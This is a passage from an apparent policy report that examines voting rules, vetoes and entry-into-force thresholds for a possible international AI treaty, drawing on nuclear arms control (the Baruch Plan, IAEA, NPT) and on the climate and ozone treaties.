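
| Member | Votes | Winning combinations it can break | Share of power |
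|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 | 60% |
| B | 49 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 20% |

B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power. If the threshold were 100, all three would have equal power, since each could block a decision. This measure is usually called the Banzhaf index, after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. The British scientist Lionel Penrose had described the same idea in 1946.

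The founders of the European Economic Community made a mistake of this kind in 1958. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Most decisions needed twelve votes. Luxembourg could change the outcome of these only if the other members cast exactly eleven votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. An AI body with nearly 200 members and several kinds of majority could easily contain similar mistakes, so a small country should calculate its voting power before it signs.

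Penrose also asked how to give people in different countries equal influence. In a close national vote, one voter's chance of deciding the result is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the population. A country's power should therefore grow with the square root of its population. The square-root allocation of seats in a world parliament is based on this reasoning.

Both men treated every combination of votes as equally likely, which helps in judging voting rules but not in predicting how countries will vote. In the population and GDP example, the United States is more likely to vote with its allies than with China. Together with the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia, it would have about 35 per cent of the votes, roughly the share needed to block a decision.

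### Going ahead without the objector

Another alternative is an opt-out, which lets the majority adopt a rule while exempting states that object. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, for example, amendments apply to every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so a government cannot hold up an amendment by failing to respond. The United States rejected a set of amendments in 2025, and they still took effect for other states.

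Opt-outs work badly when the objector can spoil the result for everyone. In 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization gave the EU a quota of about 3,400 tonnes of Greenland halibut. The EU used its right to object and set its own quota of more than 18,000 tonnes. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler. An opt-out from a common format for AI safety reports would be harmless, but an opt-out from a cap on AI training would appeal most to the countries whose companies wanted to exceed it.

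A threshold for entry into force lets a treaty start without everyone, and can also protect governments that are afraid to go first. A state can ratify knowing that the treaty will not bind it until enough others have ratified. Barrett suggests that these clauses mostly help states to coordinate and do not stop free-riding. In his game, requiring all hundred states to ratify would not force everyone to join. If only 99 ratified, they would be better off changing the clause and going ahead, and the hundredth state would know this.

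Where one defector can defeat the whole effort, the threat not to start is much more believable, because 99 countries would gain nothing by holding back without the hundredth. This favors a high threshold for an AI treaty, preferably one that counts advanced chips as well as states. But a high threshold would let whoever owns the chips delay the treaty forever. With a low threshold, the treaty would start sooner but, like Guerreschi and Savio's charter, possibly without any leading AI country.

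Supporters can also take a blocked text to another forum. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. A few days later its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough. It passed by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The vote got around the three governments' veto but could not make them join. Powerful states can also change forums. If a majority at the UN voted for strict limits on AI, China could direct its partners to the organisation it leads in Shanghai, and the United States could make a separate deal with its allies.

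### Changing what happens when talks fail

A veto is most valuable to a government that prefers the existing rule, because that rule usually stays in place when members can't agree. A treaty can change this by specifying a different rule to apply in a deadlock. If the training cap fell by two-thirds every year unless members voted to keep it, the cuts would roughly cancel out the improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, so a deadlock would no longer weaken the limit. If the MIRI draft had such a clause, a founder that wanted faster development would have to persuade the other founder instead of waiting.

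The fallback has to be bad enough to make both sides bargain, but not so bad that one of them leaves. Getting this right is hard even within one country. In 2011 the US Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if the parties could not agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The cuts were meant to be too unpleasant for either party to accept, but the parties still failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013.

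Governments would also have to accept the fallback. One that wanted to keep building larger models would see that an automatic reduction favoured its opponents, and would probably fight over that clause as hard as over the cap itself. But negotiators would have to overcome that resistance only once, rather than every year.

### The case for keeping vetoes

The main argument for vetoes is that great powers leave organisations that outvote them on matters they consider vital. In February 1933 the League of Nations Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's claims in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, but could not block the report because the League did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. The next month Japan announced that it was leaving, and it kept Manchuria until 1945. By contrast, none of the five countries with a veto in the UN Security Council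 has ever left the UN. At the founding conference in San Francisco, the American senator Tom Connally told smaller states that if they killed the veto there would be no Charter, and tore up a copy to make his point.

A veto can also prevent a decision that would be dangerous to enforce. If an AI body voted to shut down Chinese data centres against China's will, its members would have to either ignore their own decision or confront a nuclear power, so it might be better for the vote to fail. Advocates of majority rule sometimes write as if passing a decision were harder than enforcing it.

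Vetoes also protect minorities, but this is a weaker argument for giving vetoes to a few countries than for unanimity. Unanimity protects every member, as Buchanan and Tullock say, while a veto for two or five named countries protects only those countries and any friends they choose to help. Smaller states would be better off with a double majority, or with a rule that the body could not take away certain rights, such as access to safe models, without their consent.

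A veto can protect the government that a rule is meant to restrain. In February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution demanding that it withdraw. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has normally had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, but the debate cannot overturn the veto.

A formal veto for the United States and China over a cap on frontier training would probably do less harm than it seems, because neither country could be forced to comply anyway. The veto would do much more harm if it also let them stop other members from sharing test results, investigating an incident or regulating AI products in their own markets, because the other members could do these things without American or Chinese participation. A sensible compromise would give each great power a veto over new limits on its own developers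 and decide everything else by majority vote. The United States and China might still want a broader veto, but they would find it harder to claim that they needed one for their security.

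## What does nuclear governance show?

In 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed an international authority over nuclear technology whose punishments no great power could veto. The plan failed, and the institutions that governments built later were much weaker, though they have lasted.

### The plan of 1946

Early in 1946, the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to prevent an atomic arms race. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that inspection would not be enough. The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could keep licensed power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the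 consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The consultants admitted that the plan would eventually remove nearly all of America's nuclear advantages, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch changed it to leave mining and refining to private industry and put much more weight on punishment, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). He argued that debate would take too long, since a country that seized one of the Authority's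 plants might have a bomb within a year. He kept the Authority's monopoly on dangerous work partly because it made inspection easier. If nobody else could lawfully run such a plant, inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that put disarmament first.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones | Destruction of all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
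| American bombs | Kept until the system of control works | Destroyed at once |
| Dangerous plants | Under the Authority's management | No international management |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

On 31 December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan was "a dead letter", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

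### Why it failed

The Baruch Plan was further from success than the vote suggests, because even without its veto clause the two sides would still have disagreed about who should give up what first. Many people blamed the clause, and Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already calling it "unrealistic" in private. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real punishment for a great power would have been the threat of war.

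That disagreement came from the American monopoly. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. If the Americans walked out after the survey, they would still have their bombs and know much more about the Soviet Union. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, because it required the Americans to disarm before anyone had shown that inspections worked.

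A fairer sequence would probably not have been enough either. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council, but according to the Wilson Center's account, this doesn't mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost any hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

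Mistrust over Poland, Germany and Iran made this worse, as did the discovery of Soviet spies. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, which Stalin saw as a grave danger, and better relations might not have solved that problem. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than were necessary to produce it. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or Stalin's death in 1945. Stalin's determination to have a bomb looks like the most important cause, and the veto clause the least important.

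### What governments built instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board chooses 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority decides most questions, while the budget and a few other matters require a two-thirds majority.

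Most of the agency's inspections now rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty does not require the five to accept inspections. An AI treaty on the same pattern could require inspections in every country except the United States and China.

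The system handles a suspected breach in stages.

1. A state declares its nuclear material and the places where it keeps it.
2. Inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb is missing, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.
3. If the state has accepted an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces.
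4. The Director General reports any serious problem to the Board, which can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote.
5. The Board refers the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. They are the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

Governments adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 because the earlier rules had failed in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme there, partly located at a site they had been visiting for years.

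No single state can stop the Board from reporting a breach, but the veto returns when the Council has to act.

| State | Board's vote to refer it | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2003 | 31 to 0, 2 abstentions | Nothing until its missile and nuclear tests in 2006 |
| Iran, 2006 | 27 to 3, 5 abstentions | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | 17 to 6, 11 abstentions | Nothing |

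Diplomats once found a way to apply Baruch's principle. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions, but any of the major powers in the deal could complain of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but Iran's friends on the Council could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

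The penalty did not bring the inspectors back. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, soon after the Board found Iran in non-compliance. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites the United States had hit.

### The treaty's record

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Libya joined but secretly broke the rules, then gave up its programme in 2003 under American and British pressure. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

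In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The treaty helped by giving governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb, which made it safer for the neighbours not to build one. It was not the only reason, because countries such as Germany and Japan also relied on American protection.

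Disarmament has gone less well. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. That is far below the Cold War peak, but the reductions came mostly from bargains between Washington and Moscow, and some of the nine are now expanding their arsenals.

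### What one objector can do

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiates arms treaties for the whole world, has 65 members and decides by consensus, even on its own programme of work. It has not produced a treaty since 1996. In 2009 it agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs, but Pakistan blocked the talks. Pakistan feared that the ban would lock in India's larger stockpile, much as the Soviet Union had feared that Baruch's plan would lock in America's lead.

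The conference's last text, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still done some good. Its monitoring stations already operate and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and no other country has announced a test since 1998.

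Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it, also by consensus. They last agreed on a final document in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Agreement failed in 2015 because the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 because Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

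In May 2026 the main obstacle to consensus was the statement that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The chair had already cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept, and the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons was also dropped. The chair finally decided not to put the document forward. The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by turning them into a separate decision, but the attempt failed after China and Russia objected.

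Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three failures came from a single regional dispute and argues that the conferences should stop focusing on such disputes. That would help, but under consensus a government can still block everything else until it gets its way on the issue it cares about most. The treaty remains binding when a review fails, but its members lose a chance to update it, and the next conference is not until 2031. Under an AI treaty, a limit on training would have to be revised sooner than that.

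The consensus rule has also held up talks on AI weapons. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to keep working until 2028 on possible rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where 128 states decide by consensus. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open treaty negotiations failed.

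The delegates had a text to work from. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts had already reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be legally binding. After the same forum failed in 2021, campaigners called it a dead end and suggested that willing states go ahead on their own.

### Leaving the room

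States have done this several times.

| Treaty | What blocked it | How supporters adopted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1996 | India, in the Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly, 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions | Still not in force |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Consensus in the conventional weapons talks | A separate conference in Oslo, where two thirds could settle disputes | 122 states signed that December, without the US, Russia or China |
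| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Opposition from the nuclear-armed states | A UN conference, 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | In force since 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |

Supporters of the test ban got around India's objection to the text by moving it to the General Assembly, but any of 44 states, including India, could still keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

The landmine ban did much better. Canada invited governments that already wanted a ban, and the Oslo conference refused to weaken the treaty to satisfy the United States. In December 1997 the UN General Assembly voted 142 to 0, with 18 abstentions, to invite all states to join. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty could work without the great powers because a country that clears its own mines makes its own people safer, whatever Russia or China does. But Russia's actions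 still mattered to members, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has not led to the removal of any warheads. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful to own, as the landmine campaign partly did for mines, but that may take decades. The Netherlands, a NATO member, cast the only vote against the treaty, and the nuclear-armed states did not take part.

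A treaty on autonomous weapons would fall between these examples. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, so supporters could probably adopt a text there. Such a treaty could stop many countries from buying these weapons and discourage companies from selling them. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to the nuclear ban, because only a few states host the companies that might build it.

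### How much AI resembles the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many use that history as a warning, as a source of concepts such as deterrence, or as evidence that governments can seriously consider radical ideas, rather than as a template. Differences between the two technologies do little to weaken these uses, and sometimes the difference is itself the lesson. They matter much more to anyone who wants to copy an institution such as the IAEA.

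The best case for copying nuclear governance is that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes slowly, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability. Nuclear history gives a reason to distrust estimates of how long a shortage will last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium and would need revolutionary extraction techniques to use the rest, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

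Large AI data centres are at least as visible as nuclear plants, but it is harder to tell what they are doing. Baruch's inspectors could have treated any unauthorised plant as a violation, whereas a data centre training a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that checking an AI treaty need not be harder than checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Even then, inspectors could not detect the theft of a model as they can detect missing plutonium by weighing it, because a thief can copy a trained model and leave the original in place.

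Companies lead the development of AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the IAEA inspects privately owned power stations in Japan with the Japanese government's consent, and the American government could agree to similar inspections of its AI companies. The greater obstacle is how much money is at stake. As Zaidi and Dafoe observe, the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear in the 1940s, while businesses worldwide already depend on AI. Baruch was asking governments to give up a weapon and an uncertain source of electricity, but strict limits on AI could hurt companies that voters work for and invest in.

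There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of nuclear weapons. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the disputes over AI risk with the reaction to Hiroshima. The hacking of Hugging Face in 2026 alarmed governments, but it caused no visible destruction like Hiroshima's. Still, a shared fear might not be enough. The 1946 negotiations failed even though everyone there knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

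Twenty years later the superpowers did agree on the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that this became possible only once each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. By then, extra warheads added little to their security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point of diminishing returns for AI, since a government might always expect a better system to give it an advantage. If they are right, the United States and China have less reason to stop than the superpowers had in 1968.

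The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricted other countries but let the United States and the Soviet Union go on building nuclear weapons. It is therefore a better precedent for an agreement in which the United States and China keep dangerous AI from others than for one in which they limit themselves. The treaties that did limit American and Russian arsenals came later and have been less durable. New START, the last of them, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

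## What do the climate and ozone treaties show?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the main treaty on the ozone layer, restricts chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members can outvote a reluctant country and bind it to deeper cuts. The main climate treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, the parent of later agreements on greenhouse gases. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they cannot bind a country this way. The Montreal Protocol has worked much better, though its voting rule may not be the main reason.

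### How the climate convention lost its voting rule

The convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first annual conference (COP), held in Berlin in 1995. Draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus proved impossible. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) calls this rule unremarkable by UN standards, and the ozone treaties were among the models for the draft. But Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted on consensus for every decision of substance. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, and openly passed them notes during meetings until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

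The oil exporters had some help from richer countries in blocking a voting rule. The United States and France wanted financial decisions made by consensus, while developing countries wanted them put to a vote. Requiring a double majority of donors and recipients might have satisfied both groups, but the United States and some EU countries refused. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including those on finance. This had no chance of being adopted because the donors would always have been outvoted. The conference has applied the draft rules ever since, except for rule 42, which covers voting.

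The climate treaty's drafters should have settled the voting rule before the treaty came into force. By 1995 members were about to negotiate binding emissions cuts, so the oil exporters knew what they would be giving up. An AI treaty that postponed its voting rule to the first meeting would invite the same fight.

### When one objection is enough

The climate convention does not define consensus, so a great deal has depended on who was objecting and who was in the chair.

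| Conference | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | No formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The chair overruled it |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The chair ignored Russia's request to speak |
| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | The conference did not "welcome" a scientific report |

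At the Copenhagen climate conference, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, negotiated an accord under which countries would list their own climate targets. Objections from six countries stopped the conference from adopting it. A year later, the Cancún Agreements included much of the accord. Bolivia objected that they were too weak, but the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, declared that "consensus does not mean unanimity" and adopted them.

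Bolivia could do little about it, but after its treatment at Doha, Russia demanded a review of how decisions were made, and in 2013 the dispute over that demand paralysed one of the convention's negotiating bodies for a whole session. A bold chair can therefore overrule a small, isolated country, but overruling a great power is risky.

Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed a more orderly solution in 2011. They wanted to add a voting rule to the convention by amendment, which members can adopt by a three-quarters majority. UNFCCC's *Revised proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico* (2011) would have let three quarters of the members voting take a decision after efforts at consensus had failed. It kept consensus for the main financial decisions, presumably to reassure donors. But an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so the voting rule might have applied to some members and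 not others.

The proposal never won enough support. Associated Press (2011) reported that both large and small countries were guarding their power to block agreements. Members stopped discussing the proposal in 2018 and postponed it again in November 2026 (Goodfellow, *The COP we need*, 2026). Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led that year's negotiations, complained that "you also need consensus to change consensus" (National Herald, *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*). Formally, a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment, but the countries that most want to keep their veto would not ratify it, so Bowen is close to right in practice.

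### Paris and the self-set pledge

The 2015 Paris Agreement avoided most of this problem by letting each country choose its own target. A country has to submit a target, report on its progress and submit a more ambitious target every five years. It does not have to meet its target, and it faces no penalty if it fails. Since countries do not vote on one another's targets, none of them needs a veto to protect its own.

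The agreement could take effect only after ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. On the figures used for this purpose, China accounted for about 20 per cent, the United States for 18 and Russia for 7.5. If China and the United States had both refused, the other countries would still have accounted for 62 per cent. If Russia had refused too, the total would have fallen to 54.5 per cent, just short of the threshold. A very small group of countries could therefore block the agreement, though no single country could. China and the United States joined at the same time in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force two months later.

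The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could not take effect until developed countries with 55 per cent of the group's emissions had ratified it. The United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify, so Russia, with 17 per cent, could block the treaty. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. An AI treaty that needed ratification by countries with 55 per cent of the world's AI computing power could also be blocked by one country, because the United States probably has more than half of that power.

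The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country, but their pledges are too weak. *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) gives the UN Environment Programme's latest figures comparing the pledges with the path on which warming would exceed 1.5°C by the least and then return to it.

| Cut in emissions from 2025 | Needed | If countries fully carry out their pledges |
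|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

With emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, the gap in 2035 would be about 18 to 20 billion tonnes a year. Carrying out the pledges and continuing similar efforts would limit warming to about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies.

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, points out that projections of warming were close to 5°C before the Paris Agreement. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit for the drop since then, though solar panels and batteries have also become much cheaper. It has done little to keep members that want to leave. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Because of its departure, the UN stopped counting the American pledge, which made the gap between what countries had promised and what they were doing appear to shrink.

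Partial success may also help more with climate change than with AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air reduces warming a little, no matter who cuts it, whereas a single defector could defeat a cap on AI training. Self-set pledges would suit safety tests and incident reports better than a training cap, because each company's improvement helps even if others don't improve.

### Belém and Antalya

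COP30, held in the Brazilian city of Belém in 2025, shows what members can and cannot still decide by consensus. They adopted 56 decisions. The United States sent no delegation, for the first time since 1992, but this did not prevent consensus because an absent country cannot object. Members could not agree on fossil fuels or deforestation, so Brazil announced that it would write "roadmaps" on both itself, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

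COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, went worse. It was the first COP since 2009 to end without an overall agreement, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). The Turkish and Australian hosts had proposed an "Antalya pact" as the main political decision. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, refused any mention of moving away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the hosts left it out, and that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries then rejected the pact in the final hours. Members did agree on 36 other items, according to the hosts' count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

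The result revived calls for voting, but it is hard to tell what a vote would have produced. European Parliament Research says that more than 130 parties refused a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, reject a similar claim by the EU. They say that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support its demand, and that many of these would have accepted the pact. Part of their account relies on unnamed sources, and their publisher, Third World Network, tends to side with developing countries. The European Parliament is not neutral either.

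Suppose that all 197 states in the convention had voted on whether to mention fossil fuels.

| Rule | Votes needed | With 130 in favour | With 100 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, as Panama wants | 99 | Passes | Fails |
| Two thirds, draft rule 42 | 132 | Just fails | Fails |
| Three quarters, Papua New Guinea and Mexico | 148 | Fails | Fails |
| Seven eighths | 173 | Fails | Fails |

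Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* suggests a seven-eighths majority as one option, and argues that this or a double majority would "almost certainly" have produced much stronger language at past conferences. That may be true when only a handful of countries object. But 25 states could block a decision under a seven-eighths rule, and the 22 members of the Arab League could do so with Russia, Iran and Venezuela. If Chatterjee and Kung are right about the numbers, a simple majority might even have adopted the weak pact over the objections of the EU and the Marshall Islands. Supporters of strict AI limits would therefore need to know how many governments agree with them before backing majority voting.

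### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

The first version of the Montreal Protocol was modest. It required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and froze their use of halons, a group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. But it included a procedure for tightening the limits without a new treaty.

1. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years.
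2. Any member can propose an adjustment, such as an earlier deadline for a chemical already on the treaty's list. The other members receive the proposal at least six months before they meet.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
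4. The adjustment binds every member six months after the formal notice, including any that voted against it. Nobody has to ratify it.

About 147 members count as developing countries and about 50 do not. The developing countries could therefore reach two thirds by themselves, but the separate majorities stop either group from imposing cuts on the other. Until 1990, instead of needing separate majorities, the states in favour had to account for at least half of members' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users much more power.

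The procedure is therefore federal, although a country can still leave the treaty. Members can use it only to change the amounts and dates for chemicals already listed. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members have adopted every adjustment to the Montreal Protocol by consensus, without a vote. These include the 1990 decision to phase out CFCs completely and the 2007 decision to end the use of their first replacements, HCFCs, ten years earlier than planned. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant countries to compromise, since refusing would not necessarily have blocked an adjustment. But this is weak evidence that the voting rule helped, because members might have agreed without it.

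A later dispute suggests that the ozone treaty's members are as wary of voting as climate negotiators are. In 2009 several countries proposed an amendment to limit HFCs, newer substitutes that do not damage ozone but strongly warm the planet. India and some Gulf states resisted. Two thirds of the members could have adopted the amendment by vote, but its supporters negotiated for seven years until they had consensus. Winning a vote would have achieved little because they still needed the objectors to ratify the amendment.

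### Making it costly to stay out

The protocol's other two devices probably mattered more. One banned trade with countries outside the treaty in the controlled chemicals and, later, in some products containing them. A non-member was exempt only if it showed that it met the same limits. South Korea exported cars and refrigerators that used CFCs, and the risk of losing customers helped persuade it to join in 1992.

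Such a penalty would also stop the free-riding in Barrett's treaty game. In the earlier example with a hundred countries, a state always gains 2.5 by staying out of a treaty that others are keeping. If each state lost more than 2.5 in trade by staying out, they would all join.

The other device was a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China and India had large populations that were only starting to buy refrigerators, so their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. Both held back until richer members agreed to create the fund in 1990. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, which has received more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got about ten more years to phase out CFCs.

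Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol. Together they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, compared with 1990. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Was the ozone problem simply easier?

Sceptics say that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because few companies made CFCs and cheap substitutes were available. They are clearly right about the number of companies. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, whereas almost every business and household uses fossil fuels. DuPont could also sell the replacements, and once it expected limits at home, it had good reason to want the same limits on its foreign rivals.

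The claim about substitutes is only partly right, because governments' decision to ban CFCs helped make substitutes cheap. In 1987 companies had no ready replacement for CFCs in most refrigerators. DuPont had largely given up looking for alternatives a few years earlier because nobody would pay more for them. The treaty created a market, and chemical companies then worked much faster. Electronics companies found that they could clean many circuit boards with water-based products, or skip the cleaning altogether.

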